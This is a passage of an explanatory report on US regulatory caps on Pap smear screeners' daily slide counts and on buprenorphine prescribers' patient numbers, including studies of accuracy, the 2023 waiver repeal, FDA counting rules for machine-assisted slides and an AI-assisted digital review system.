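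High accuracy figures from a laboratory can also mislead. In 1993 a Rhode Island hospital temporarily closed its laboratory after a federal survey found serious problems, and had almost 30,000 slides re-examined. The laboratory had been right in 99.4 per cent of cases, and CDC cites this as a reason not to rescreen everything. In one of CDC's examples, however, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides in 1,000 and misses five. It is right 99.5 per cent of the time, but its miss rate is 20 per cent, because it missed five of the 25 abnormal slides. CDC treats a miss rate above 20 per cent as a possible sign of trouble and regards 5 per cent as the lowest that manual screening can achieve. The 99.4 per cent figure is therefore not enough to judge whether the Rhode Island laboratory was good or bad.

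### Why 100

Birdsong told a federal advisory committee in 2012 that a limit was clearly necessary, but that there was no "robust data" behind the figure of 100 slides. Moriarty said that officials had simply decided on the number, and that nobody had rigorously worked out the proration formula either.

Some laboratory directors told Bredt that the 100-slide limit was too high for anybody, while others thought that certain screeners did better at higher volumes because they got into a rhythm. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but changing the number alone was not enough. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed revisions to its laboratory standards that set a stricter maximum of 80 gynaecological slides over at least eight hours, an average of six minutes each.

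Moriarty suggested a better way to choose a limit: first decide what share of abnormal slides a laboratory must catch, then find the volume at which screeners catch that share. If the target were 95 per cent and screeners reached it only at 40 slides a day, the limit would have to be 40. She acknowledged that this was far below what many American screeners were reading. A laboratory would then need two and a half times as many screeners as at a limit of 100.

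### Workload limits against proficiency tests

Congress also wanted to test screeners directly. The Federal Register (2009) quotes a 1988 Senate report that called the lack of a national proficiency test "of particular concern" in cytology. A proficiency test gives screeners slides whose correct diagnosis the examiners already know. It is similar to seeding errors, except that screeners know they are being tested. Congress asked for both announced and unannounced tests, under normal working conditions as far as practicable.

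The test the department adopted in 1992 did not reproduce those conditions. It had a pass mark of 90 per cent and gave people two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes a slide, according to XIFIN's *Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009). At the pace the workload rule allows, ten slides take 48 minutes.

| Setting | Slides and hours | Average minutes per slide |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories in the 1987 exposé | 200 in an assumed eight-hour day | 2.4 |
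| Federal limit of 1990 | 120, of which at most 80 new, in six hours | 3 |
| Federal limit of 1992 | 100 in eight hours | 4.8 |
| New York's proposed limit of 2026 | 80 in eight hours | 6 |
| Federal proficiency test | 10 in two hours | 12 |

In 1995 a federal court ordered the department to propose rules for testing under normal working conditions (Federal Register, 1995). The department withdrew its proposal in March 2000, after an appeals court allowed it to give further reasons for the existing test. That test measures skill but gives little evidence of haste, because it allows 12 minutes a slide and a screener who usually hurries may do as well on it as a careful one.

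Moriarty told Paxton that workload limits had improved quality much more than proficiency tests, which she thought had mainly made people better at taking tests. Michael Henry, the director of cytology at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, saw slightly more value in the tests. He said early failures had removed some people who probably shouldn't have been screening, but a test simple enough to be fair might bring little improvement after that.

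Their view is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Moriarty argued mainly by comparison with the years before 1988, when some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of over 200 slides a day. A cap of 100 cuts such a workload in half, and most people would expect that to make a difference. She also cited research in which screeners caught fewer abnormal slides as their volume rose. Some of that research involved machines that preselect cells (covered in a later section), and it compared workloads rather than laboratories before and after the law.

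Nobody in these accounts compared miss rates before and after the cap. The cap also arrived together with the 10 per cent recheck, the five-year review and federal inspection, some of which Moriarty also credited. New slide preparation methods and tests for the virus that causes cervical cancer later changed the work again. Comparing the cap with the annual tests of screeners is also unfair to the tests, at least for the 1990s. As late as 1997, CDC reported that only Maryland had a testing programme approved under the 1988 law, and that nobody had yet determined whether annual tests could identify poor screeners. Pathologists have to take these tests, which may influence their opinion of them, although their College also runs a testing programme.

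### Better readings and fewer tests

A slower screener costs a laboratory more per slide. The Los Angeles Times reported that federal limits had increased demand for technicians, and that fewer laboratories were using cheap Pap smears to attract business. Critics of the 1988 law warned that higher prices would keep high-risk women from being tested.

The simulation study *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* estimated that cutting the miss rate from 15 to 5 per cent would prevent 66 invasive cancers for every 100,000 women of average risk, if no woman gave up screening. The fall to 5 per cent was an assumption of the model, and the slide limit was only one of the rules that might have caused it.

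Repeated testing makes up for some missed slides. CDC calculates that a laboratory that misses a quarter of abnormal slides would miss a lesion three years running only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). This assumes that each year's mistake is independent, which may be too optimistic if the same hurried laboratory reads all three slides. Careful reading therefore matters most to women who are rarely tested, and a higher price could make some of them stop being tested. The American Cancer Society expected 4,900 American women to die of invasive cervical cancer in 1997. Most would be women who had never had a Pap smear or had not had one in the previous five years, and a limit on screeners' workloads could not help them.

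## Patient limits for buprenorphine prescribers and their repeal, 2000 to 2023

The slide limit capped how many slides one person could read in a day. Federal law also capped how many patients a doctor could treat with buprenorphine, a medicine for addiction to opioids such as heroin and prescription painkillers. Buprenorphine is itself an opioid, but a partial agonist, so it acts more weakly on the same receptors in the brain. Patients often take it daily for months or years, and it prevents fatal overdoses, according to the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*.

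A prescription is a form of sign-off because a pharmacist may not supply the drug without one. Until January 2023, clinicians needed federal permission, called the X waiver, to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction, and every waiver capped the number of patients they could treat. Researchers have studied this cap much more closely than the slide limit, but their results are hard to interpret because Congress abolished the cap together with several other rules.

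### The 2000 law

Federal rules restrict methadone, the older medicine for opioid addiction, to specialised clinics. The Drug Addiction Treatment Act of 2000 waived the clinic rules for doctors who met certain conditions, letting them treat addiction with milder opioids in their own offices. Buprenorphine became the first drug to qualify under the act in October 2002.

The Congressional Record (2000) contains the bill as the House of Representatives passed it that July. The bill required a doctor to notify the government and be able to refer patients for counselling. She also needed a qualification in addiction medicine, at least eight hours of training, or similar experience, and could have no more than 30 such patients at a time. A doctor who broke these conditions risked losing her registration to prescribe controlled drugs.

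The bill does not explain the number 30, but its monitoring provisions indicate what worried Congress. For the first three years the Attorney General could examine how often doctors exceeded the limit and whether the waivers had increased illegal dispensing or possession of the drugs. Either he or the health secretary could then end the whole programme. *Barriers and facilitators to prescribing buprenorphine for treating opioid use disorder* describes the limits as a compromise between treating more people and preventing overprescribing and misuse. Some patients sell their medicine, which regulators call diversion, and some doctors run "pill mills", where anyone who pays gets a prescription. A cap keeps any one doctor from building a large pill mill.

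The patient limit did much less to ensure that doctors examined each patient. The slide rule sets a minimum average time, but the patient limit covered only the number of people under treatment. A doctor who gave each of 30 patients one 15-minute visit a month would spend 7.5 hours a month on them. With 275 patients, the highest limit ever allowed, she would need almost 69 hours, or about three hours every working day. She could also have complied with either limit while giving each patient two minutes. In 2016 somebody proposed requiring doctors with the highest limit to see every patient at least monthly. The health department replied that many such suggestions were beyond the scope of its rule.

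### From 30 patients to 275

The first limit, 30 patients, applied to a whole group practice as well as to each doctor, so a clinic with ten qualified doctors could treat only 30 patients in total. As a result, many group practices did not offer buprenorphine, according to Psychiatric News, the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association. Within a few years Congress lifted the limit on groups and kept the one on individuals.

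Doctors then pressed for a higher individual limit. In a 2006 federal survey, Psychiatric News reported, more than a quarter of prescribing doctors said the cap kept them from meeting demand. The American Medical Association and other societies wanted the limit lifted, according to American Medical News' *Buprenorphine patient cap increased* (2007). In December 2006 Congress allowed doctors to treat up to 100 patients after a year under the 30-patient limit.

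The 2000 law also let the health department change the limit by regulation, which it did in 2016. The department's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) first proposed a limit of 200. SAMHSA's final rule, *Medication Assisted Treatment for Opioid Use Disorders* (2016), raised the limit to 275, effective 8 August 2016.

Doctors had to meet much stricter conditions for this limit than for the lower ones. They had to have held a 100-patient waiver for at least a year. They also needed either an extra credential in addiction medicine or a practice that met a list of requirements, including emergency cover outside office hours, access to case management and acceptance of insurance. The practice had to register with the state's prescription monitoring programme, a database of the controlled drugs that patients receive. Doctors who had lost their Medicare billing rights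 or broken the controlled-drugs law could not apply.

The applicant also promised in writing to follow recognised guidelines, to provide or arrange counselling, and to follow a plan for preventing diversion, which she did not have to send to SAMHSA. Approval lasted three years. Under a further rule from SAMHSA (2016), in force from 27 October, she had to report annually how many patients she had in each month, how many received counselling or a referral for it, and what her diversion plan contained.

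Some of these conditions addressed companies' ability to get around a cap on individual doctors by hiring several of them. Four doctors with 100-patient waivers can together treat 400 people. The department wanted to limit the growth of group practices that existed only to pool their doctors' allowances and "maximize revenue" without offering the full range of care.

The department partly based the limit of 275 on a 2013 survey, which suggested that specialised clinics could manage an average of 262 to 334 patients at a time. It chose a figure near the bottom of that range because doctors' offices are less tightly regulated. But a clinic has a whole staff, and the department applied the figure to a single doctor. The survey also did not identify the caseload at which care gets worse, which a regulator would need to know to justify a cap.

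In 2016 Congress also let nurse practitioners and physician assistants obtain waivers after 24 hours of training, and in April 2021 the department exempted clinicians with no more than 30 patients from the eight-hour course, according to *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver. Congress repealed the waiver and all the patient limits in a large federal budget law in December 2022. The requirement ended on 12 January 2023, according to the University of Michigan.

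### How many patients prescribers had

Before the 2016 rule, the department had mixed evidence about whether the 100-patient limit was restricting treatment. Its own analysis of three states found that only about 5 per cent of doctors with that limit were at or near it. In a survey by the American Society of Addiction Medicine, 42 per cent of respondents were treating more than 80 patients, and 61 per cent reported more demand than the limit allowed. Only about a third of the society's members answered, and they were specialists, who tend to have the largest caseloads. John Renner, an addiction psychiatrist, warned in Psychiatric News (2016) that higher limits might not lead many doctors to treat more patients.

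*Monthly Patient Volumes of Buprenorphine-Waivered Clinicians in the US* (Duncan, Anderman and colleagues, 2020) provides the best national count. It matched federal lists of clinicians with waivers to a large sample of prescriptions to estimate each clinician's monthly number of patients between April 2017 and January 2019. Only half of the 55,938 clinicians had prescribed buprenorphine.

| Patient limit | Clinicians with a waiver | Share who prescribed | Median patients per month | Patients at the 90th percentile |
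|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42,508 | 39% | 3.4 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 8,923 | 84% | 23.9 | 99.6 |
| 275 | 4,507 | 98% | 101.5 | 257.3 |

Among clinicians who prescribed buprenorphine, the typical one treated far fewer patients than the law allowed, and even at the 90th percentile, a clinician with a limit of 30 had about 22 patients. Duncan and colleagues concluded that most clinicians were below their limits and that other barriers, such as low payment and worries about the Drug Enforcement Administration, deserved attention.

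That is right for most clinicians, but it understates how much the cap mattered to patients. Doctors who reached the 100-patient limit could move up to the next one, so many of those who stayed there did not need a higher limit. Half of the 4,419 active clinicians in the top group had more than 100 patients, which would have been illegal before August 2016.

The table's percentiles give a rough minimum for the effect. The busiest tenth, about 442 clinicians, each had at least 157 patients more than the old limit of 100 allowed. The next 15 per cent, about 663 clinicians, each had at least 71 more. Together, these clinicians had more than 115,000 patients whom they could not have treated under the old limit. The health department had forecast that the new limit could give 70,000 more people access, according to The DO's *HHS raises patient limit physicians can treat for opioid use disorders*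 (2016).

The estimate includes some people who would otherwise have found another doctor rather than gone without treatment, and it counts a patient with two prescribers twice. Duncan and colleagues also lacked exact prescription dates, so their monthly totals may exceed the number of patients at any one moment. But there was clearly demand for the highest limit, which 4,507 clinicians had by the third year, compared with the 700 to 2,400 the department had expected.

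Few clinicians reached a limit, but a small share of prescribers provided most of the treatment. *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers* (Schuler, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) covers about 109,000 clinicians who prescribed buprenorphine between 2009 and 2018. Fewer than one in ten ever averaged 30 or more patients a month over a year, and most of the others had only one or two. The paper cites earlier research in which the top 17 per cent of prescribers accounted for over 80 per cent of the buprenorphine that pharmacies dispensed in 2018. A volume cap can therefore affect very few professionals and still keep many patients from treatment.

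### Treatment, quality and diversion as the limit rose

After Congress raised the limit to 100, nearly a quarter of eligible doctors applied for it within the first year, and research that SAMHSA cites found that use of the drug rose significantly. *Association of Buprenorphine-Waivered Physician Supply With Buprenorphine Treatment Use* found that, among people on Medicaid, two more doctors with a 100-patient waiver per million residents were associated with 0.46 more buprenorphine prescriptions per 1,000 enrollees each quarter, a rise of 5.6 per cent. The same increase in doctors was associated with a 0.6 per cent fall in opioid prescriptions overall. The estimates control for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but states that started to promote treatment may have gained both more doctors and more prescriptions for that reason.

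There is much less evidence on whether care got worse. The fullest official assessment is Westat and the Avisa Group's *The SAMHSA Evaluation of the Impact of the DATA Waiver Program* (2006), done under the 30-patient limit. Westat followed about 433 patients from 132 offices and clinics. Six months after starting treatment, 60 per cent were still in it and another 15 per cent had completed it. Of the patients whom interviewers reached, 81 per cent said they had not misused opioids in the previous 30 days, but nobody checked their answers with drug tests. The evaluators thought the results at least as good as those of other recent studies. Because every doctor had the same low limit, the study cannot show whether the limit contributed to these results.

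Neither Duncan and colleagues nor the Medicaid study measured diversion or the quality of care. The annual reports that SAMHSA required from 2016 could have allowed a partial comparison, for instance of how many patients received counselling from doctors with 90 patients and from doctors with 270, but it would have relied on the doctors' own figures.

Schuler and colleagues examined state rules that required doctors to do more for each patient. After states made doctors check the monitoring database before prescribing, the share of prescribers with 30 or more patients fell, by 4.1 percentage points in the third year. Some doctors may have stopped careless prescribing, and others may have given up useful work because of the extra effort, but the study cannot separate these explanations. In states that made counselling compulsory, the share with 30 or more patients rose by 3 to 5 points, although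 one would expect an added burden to lower it. But the share had already risen by 3.5 points in the year before the rule took effect, so the rule may not have been the cause.

### After the repeal

Most researchers who studied the repeal found many more prescribers but hardly any more patients. Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that more than 53,600 clinicians prescribed buprenorphine in December 2023, about 11,500, or 27 per cent, more than a year earlier. Between 810,000 and 830,000 people received the drug each month in 2022, and this number changed little during 2023. In December 2023, 48,200 people started treatment, compared with 46,500 a year earlier.

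The number of patients stayed the same while the number of prescribers grew, so the average caseload fell. Dividing 820,000 patients by the number of prescribers gives about 19 patients each in December 2022 and 15 in December 2023. A time-series study of individual prescribers in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* found the same pattern. According to This Week in Addiction Medicine's *Prescriber-Level Changes in Buprenorphine Dispensing in the USA* (2025), the number of prescribers rose significantly after the repeal, while the average prescriber had fewer patients and wrote fewer prescriptions.

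The average number of patients per prescriber can fall without existing prescribers cutting back. If 100 clinicians have 20 patients each and 27 new prescribers start with two patients each, the total rises from 2,000 to 2,054, less than 3 per cent. The average falls from 20 to about 16, even though the original 100 still have 20 patients each.

Bilden, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Eliminating the X Waiver on Buprenorphine Dispensation*, studied 63 counties in Pennsylvania. They reasoned that the repeal should have helped most where few clinicians had waivers, so they compared the change in dispensing in the 32 counties below the median for waivered clinicians with the change in the 31 above it. The estimated difference was minus 0.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval minus 7.5 to plus 6.2 per cent). They also found no significant effect in the counties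 with the most overdose deaths. The interval is wide enough to include a modest effect, and the method would miss any benefit that both groups shared equally.

*The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* (Hayes, Cash and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly prescriptions in the 12 months before and after the policy changes and found no change in the total.

Other national research makes the comparison with 2022 harder to interpret. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* describes two Pew-supported studies that a team led by Rutgers University published in 2025. One found that the number of buprenorphine patients grew from May 2021 to December 2022, then stagnated and even fell in the months after the repeal. At about the same time, states resumed the Medicaid eligibility checks they had suspended during the pandemic.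 Medicaid is the leading payer for buprenorphine, so loss of coverage may have offset some of the repeal's benefit. The other study found that between 2018 and 2024 prescribing rose by 27.3 per cent in states that expanded Medicaid during that period and fell by 2.1 per cent in states that never did.

Two results are more favourable to the repeal. *Assessing the Initial Impact of X-Waiver Elimination on Buprenorphine Prescribing* (2026) compared electronic health records from 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds that a newly diagnosed patient would start buprenorphine were 14 per cent higher in the second period. The unadjusted share rose only from 18.8 to 19.6 per cent, an increase in odds of about 5 per cent, so most of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. The study also has no comparison group unaffected by the repeal. A conference poster,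 *Impact of Federal X Waiver Removal on Buprenorphine Prescription Patterns* (2025), reported 4.2 per cent more Medicare prescription claims in 2023 than in 2022. Claims from nurse practitioners and physician assistants grew by 12.6 per cent, while those from psychiatrists and addiction specialists fell by 9.6 per cent, so some of the change was a transfer of work between professions.

### Separating the cap from the other rules

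The repeal abolished the notification, the special registration, the remaining training requirement and the patient limit on the same day, so a study that compares the months before and after measures the combined effect of removing all four. If the number of patients did not increase, the cap may have been irrelevant, or its removal may have helped a little while something else got worse.

Earlier changes to single rules offer better clues. The 2021 exemption removed the training requirement for clinicians with up to 30 patients but kept their limit in place. If training had been the main obstacle, many clinicians should have signed up and started treating people. *Changes in US Clinician Waivers to Prescribe Buprenorphine Management* found a net gain of only 157 clinicians with 30-patient waivers between the third and fourth quarters of 2021, compared with an average of 3,287 a quarter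 before the pandemic. Some clinicians had moved up to higher limits, which reduces the net figure, and the pandemic had caused many other disruptions.

In the survey *Characteristics and Prescribing Patterns of Clinicians Waivered to Prescribe Buprenorphine*, 75 per cent of prescribers who used the training exemption had only one to four patients in an average month, compared with 60 per cent of those with earlier waivers. The time-series study of individual prescribers also found that relaxing the training rule had largely left prescribing unchanged.

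In 2007 and 2016 the government raised the limit and kept the eight-hour course. Thousands of doctors took up the higher limit each time, and after 2016 about half of those who had it exceeded the old one. The 2016 change is also an imperfect test, because nurse practitioners gained access to waivers in the same period and the highest limit came with many new conditions.

Most likely, the limits of 30 and 100 patients constrained a small group of busy doctors, and the limit of 275 was high enough for most of them. By 2023, the repeal mainly brought in clinicians whom the training and registration rules had kept out. Each wanted to treat a handful of patients, so they could not add much treatment quickly.

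A direct test of the cap would follow clinicians who had 250 or more patients at the end of 2022. If the limit had held them back, many should have passed 275 during 2023. Clinicians with 50 patients, whom the cap did not affect, would show the effect of other changes that year. Average caseloads cannot show whether the cap mattered, because newcomers lower the average. The Pennsylvania comparison cannot either, because it ranked counties by the number of clinicians with waivers. That is a sensible measure of how much the registration rule mattered, but a county with few such clinicians might have none near their limit.

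### The arguments over a cap

Supporters of limits told the health department in 2016 that buprenorphine is itself diverted and misused. Some wanted more prescribers instead of higher limits for existing ones. Others worried about clinics owned by non-physicians, or staffed by part-time doctors with new waivers and no full-time specialist in charge. The department partly agreed. It said it had to balance the "pressing need to expand access" against good care and the risk of diversion, and it refused to remove the limit even for certified specialists.

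Opponents' main objection was that a doctor could prescribe addictive painkillers to any number of people but could treat only a fixed number with buprenorphine for the addiction that might follow. Commenters asked the department either to drop the limit on buprenorphine or to set one for painkillers. It replied that Congress had imposed the buprenorphine limit.

They also argued, as the department did when it raised the limit, that doctors often lack the time to counsel patients and that a practice needs a minimum number of patients before it can afford a nurse to help. Massachusetts and Vermont had used nurses in this way to treat more people and give them more support. If this is right, a low cap can make care worse by keeping practices too small to hire the staff who would do part of the reviewing. The prescribers interviewed in *Strategies for improving treatment retention for buprenorphine/naloxone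 for opioid use disorder* made a similar point. Some wondered whether having many patients made it harder to manage those who were struggling, but in group discussions the prescribers agreed that a uniform limit was wrong because the right number depends on the support a prescriber has.

The available evidence favors the opponents of a single national limit. The limit greatly reduced access to treatment when it was 30 or 100 patients, and nobody has shown a comparable gain in quality. The opponents' case is weaker on diversion, because the studies of the repeal counted prescribers, patients and prescriptions but did not measure whether misuse rose or fell.

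Supporting clinicians may expand buprenorphine treatment more than permitting them to prescribe. The Michigan Opioid Collaborative, a programme that gives clinicians free consultations and training, spread across the state's counties in stages from 2017. The University of Michigan reports that the numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply in counties soon after the programme arrived, with no such rise in counties still waiting for it. Because counties joined at different times, this is better evidence than a comparison of two years.

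Some rules still apply after the waiver's repeal. Since mid-2023, everyone who prescribes controlled drugs has had to complete federal training on addiction. The Pew Charitable Trusts' account of the remaining state barriers lists no numerical cap on patients. Some states restrict prescribing by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and some do not let pharmacies fill prescriptions from telehealth appointments. The Rutgers team thought such rules probably contributed to low prescribing in Texas, Tennessee, Alabama, Georgia and Florida. Other states require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay.

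## The slide limit once machines preselected the cells, 2003 to 2026

Congress ended the patient limit for buprenorphine, but the federal limit of 100 Pap smear slides a day is still in force. That limit was based on a screener searching all of every slide. Since 2003, laboratories have been able to buy machines that search the slide first and show the screener only the places most likely to contain abnormal cells. Regulators have therefore had to decide how much a partly viewed slide should count toward the daily limit.

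The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these machines, the ThinPrep Imaging System, in June 2003. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) explain in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* that it scans each slide and measures the size of the cells' nuclei, how much of the cell they fill and how darkly they stain. It then selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, and an automated microscope takes the screener to each one. If she finds nothing abnormal in them, she may report the slide as negative without looking at the rest, but if she finds an abnormality in even one, she must do a full reading of the entire slide. In 2008 the FDA approved a second machine, FocalPoint, which picks ten fields.

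"Negative" was already the easier answer, and the machine made it easier still, because a screener who finds one suspicious cell must now do a second, much longer task.

### Where the limit of 200 came from

FDA at first let screeners examine 200 slides a day with the ThinPrep machine, twice the manual limit, and 170 with FocalPoint. With either machine, no more than 100 could be full readings. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012), a presentation by an FDA scientist, explains how both daily limits were calculated from the manufacturers' trials. Each trial recorded how many slides a screener examined in a day and how many hours she worked. The analysts excluded days of under four hours and data from screeners whose accuracy had dropped. They then took an hourly rate between the 85th and 90th percentiles and multiplied it by eight hours, with no allowance for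 breaks.

The highest daily average in the ThinPrep trial, 230 slides, came from someone who had screened for fewer than five hours a day. Faison considered extrapolating from short days to a full one acceptable for setting an upper limit but not for setting daily output. Even for an upper limit, this assumes that people read as well in the eighth hour as in the fourth. Lane (2011), in *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*, describes a study that casts doubt on this assumption. Two of its four screeners found significantly fewer abnormal cases in the afternoon, when they also worked faster.

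Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist who chaired a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, calculated that a screener reading 200 slides in eight hours would have 144 seconds for each. In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, he writes that handling the slide and using the computer would take 91 of those seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds a field.

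Some employers may have treated the maximum as a target. Ann Moriarty, the pathologist who doubted the science behind the original limit, told Paxton of rumours that laboratories were telling screeners to finish 200 slides before they went home. She did not know of anyone who did this.

### The Indiana workload study

Elsheikh and his colleagues tested how fast screeners could work with the ThinPrep machine before they became less accurate. They ran the study at PA Labs in Indianapolis, which handled about 90,000 Pap smears a year. Three screeners with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience examined 9,667 slides over eight weeks. The laboratory relieved them of all other duties, including checking patients' details, which normally took about a minute a slide.

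For the first three weeks the screeners worked at their usual speed. For the next three, the researchers encouraged them to go as fast as they could while still feeling safe. In the last two weeks each screener had a goal about 15 per cent above her average for the previous three weeks. The researchers described it as an expectation rather than a quota, and gave no advice on how to reach it.

The screeners did not know at first that the study would have three phases. They knew only how long it would last and that it concerned their productivity without the clerical checks. The blinding was partial, since they knew when they were asked to speed up. Colleagues outside the study rescreened every slide, which let the researchers count missed cases.

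| Measure | Usual speed | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full reading | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed cases, relative to abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The screeners saved time by looking at the fields faster and ordering fewer full readings. Their laboratory normally encouraged them to glance outside the 22 fields, but in interviews four days after the study they said they had stopped doing so and had ignored subtle signs that would usually have led them to read the whole slide. Two had used a timer. They went through some slides so fast that they could not always tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt "mentally abused" and said they could not work at that speed routinely.

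The rise in missed cases is the most worrying result and statistically the weakest, because it depends on 11 misses in the first phase and 21 in the last. The reported P value is 0.08, so a difference this large would arise by chance about eight times in 100 if speed had no effect. The usual cut-off is five. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening catches only about 30 per cent of misses, so they tripled both counts and got a P value below 0.01. Their reasoning about the true number of misses is sound, but tripling the counts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody observed the extra cases.

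The paper's figures for abnormal findings are also inconsistent. Its combined results for the final phase give 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 and a rate of 8.3 per cent, but 300 slides would be 9.7 per cent. The three screeners' individual totals add up to 267, or 8.6 per cent. If 267 is correct, the fall from 10.4 per cent is still unlikely to be due to chance, but P is about 0.02, whereas the paper reports P below 0.001. If 300 is correct, chance could easily explain the fall. The individual totals seem more reliable because they match each screener's reported percentage.

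Another result supports the view that the screeners were missing real disease. Among slides they reported as borderline, the share that tested positive for high-risk types of the virus that causes cervical cancer rose from 47.6 to 58.6 per cent. The screeners seem to have kept reporting the clearer cases while passing more of the doubtful ones as normal.

The study had only three screeners, all from one laboratory, and no comparison group that stayed at the usual speed throughout. The screeners had little time to get used to the pace and received little feedback. They also knew that colleagues would recheck everything, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, ordinary screeners also have clerical work. Elsheikh reports that a second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design with three screeners and the FocalPoint machine. As their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides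 a day, the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5 to 10.5 per cent. Elsheikh also co-authored that study, so it was not a fully independent replication.

The Indiana results do not identify a safe number of slides. The combined individual totals for the middle phase give an abnormal rate of 9.2 per cent at about 103 slides a day, roughly halfway between the rates in the other two phases. Accuracy seems to have declined gradually, with no sudden drop at 100 slides a day.

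### Counting half-slides

Laboratories and inspectors disagreed for years about how to count a slide that a screener had first looked at with the machine and then read in full. Some counted it once, and inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the limit, counted differently from those of the College of American Pathologists. In July 2010 FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* settled the matter. Looking at only the fields the machine selected counts as 0.5, a full reading as 1, and both on the same slide as 1.5. The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours.

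One of FDA's examples is a screener with a mixed day:

- 35 slides that she reads in full without the machine count as 35.
- 60 slides on which she looks only at the machine's fields count as 30.
- 20 slides on which she looks at the fields and then reads the whole slide count as 30.

She has handled 115 slides and used 95 of her limit of 100. She may take ten more slides if they all need only a look at the fields, or three if they all need a full reading.

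FDA's own calculation had produced different weights. Faison started from the 4.8 minutes that the manual limit allows for a full reading. In the ThinPrep trial, 22 per cent of slides needed one, so a day of 200 slides included 44. With *t* as the number of minutes for a look at the fields,

200 × *t* + 44 × 4.8 = 480

so *t* is about 1.35 minutes, or 0.28 of a manual slide. A look followed by a full reading takes 6.15 minutes, or 1.28 slides. The same times fit the FocalPoint trial, which Faison took as some confirmation. FDA rounded them up to 0.5 and 1.5 because they were simpler to use and safer. At the trial's rate of full readings, the new count cut the legal maximum from 200 slides a day to 138.

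Even so, the 2010 rule would not have stopped the decline in Indiana. In the final phase, the screeners averaged 118.5 slides a day and fully read 20.1 per cent of them, which counts as 83 slides under the rule. They spent 6.7 hours a day at the microscope, which would have allowed them almost 84. Two of the three would have been slightly over their personal maximum and the third well under it.

The weights also give screeners a reason not to order full readings. A screener who orders them for 25 per cent of her slides may examine 133 slides in eight hours. At 10 per cent she may examine 166, and at 3 per cent, a rate that one Irish laboratory reported, 188. Each full reading she skips lets her check the machine's fields on two more slides. Robert Bredt, an inspector, told Paxton that some people in the field objected to penalising a screener for finding something and wanted such a slide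 to count as 1. He saw some merit in their argument.

The rule is only one cause of this pressure. A full reading takes several minutes however it is counted, and the Indiana screeners cut back on full readings before the rule existed. A lower weight would reduce the penalty, but it would also let a screener with many difficult slides take on more of them than she has time for. The incentive affects only screeners near their maximum, but they are the ones the limit is meant to restrain.

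### The cytology society's lower figures

In September 2011, Elsheikh's task force addressed this incentive by advising laboratories to fully read at least 15 per cent of machine-guided slides, or twice the percentage in which they find abnormal cells, whichever is higher. A laboratory that finds abnormalities in 10 per cent of its slides should read 20 per cent in full. This minimum is easy to check from records, but a screener could meet it by rushing through full readings of slides she already believes are normal.

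The task force also recommended that nobody screen Pap smears for more than seven hours a day, with compulsory breaks. It wanted laboratories to average no more than 70 slides per screener per day under the 2010 count. That allows 140 slides if none needs a full reading, or 100 if a fifth do. The screeners in Indiana averaged 66 at their usual speed, which would have met this recommendation, but 83 in the final phase.

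Four professional societies endorsed the advice, but it has no legal force. Many laboratories may not have needed it. In a survey of 31 laboratories, all the hospital laboratories averaged under 100 slides a day, before any weighting, and 88 per cent of the others averaged 120 or fewer. Large commercial laboratories, where pressure to work fast might be greatest, hardly took part. Elsheikh (2015) still argued that the workloads FDA allowed were too high and might put patients at risk.

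Regulators considered replacing the fixed weights. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), an FDA presentation, drew on a CDC study that timed 102 screeners. Their median time for a full reading was close to the 4.8 minutes that the limit of 100 implies, but the limit might have to change to suit slower readers, at the 75th percentile. Gutierrez proposed giving each screener her own weights, which the machine would calculate from her recent work and update every few weeks.

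This would have produced an automatic log of review times, a great improvement on the paper forms that Bredt had to add up himself. It could also have rewarded haste, because if a screener sped up and the machine recorded shorter times, each slide would count for less toward her limit and she could take on more. Gutierrez suggested restricting the weights to a range, perhaps from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which would have limited the problem but not removed it. The fixed weights were still in use when FDA had to decide how to count slides read with AI.

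### AI reading of digital slides

Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System replaces the microscope with a screen. It images the whole slide, and an AI program picks out the cells most relevant to a diagnosis and arranges them in a gallery. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes five rows of six images, with six more per row available on request. The screener must look at the entire gallery and can also browse the whole-slide image. If she is still uncertain, she examines the glass slide under a microscope. Innolitics' *Digital Cervical Cytology Slide Imaging System With Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, a consultancy's copy of FDA data, lists no other device in this class.

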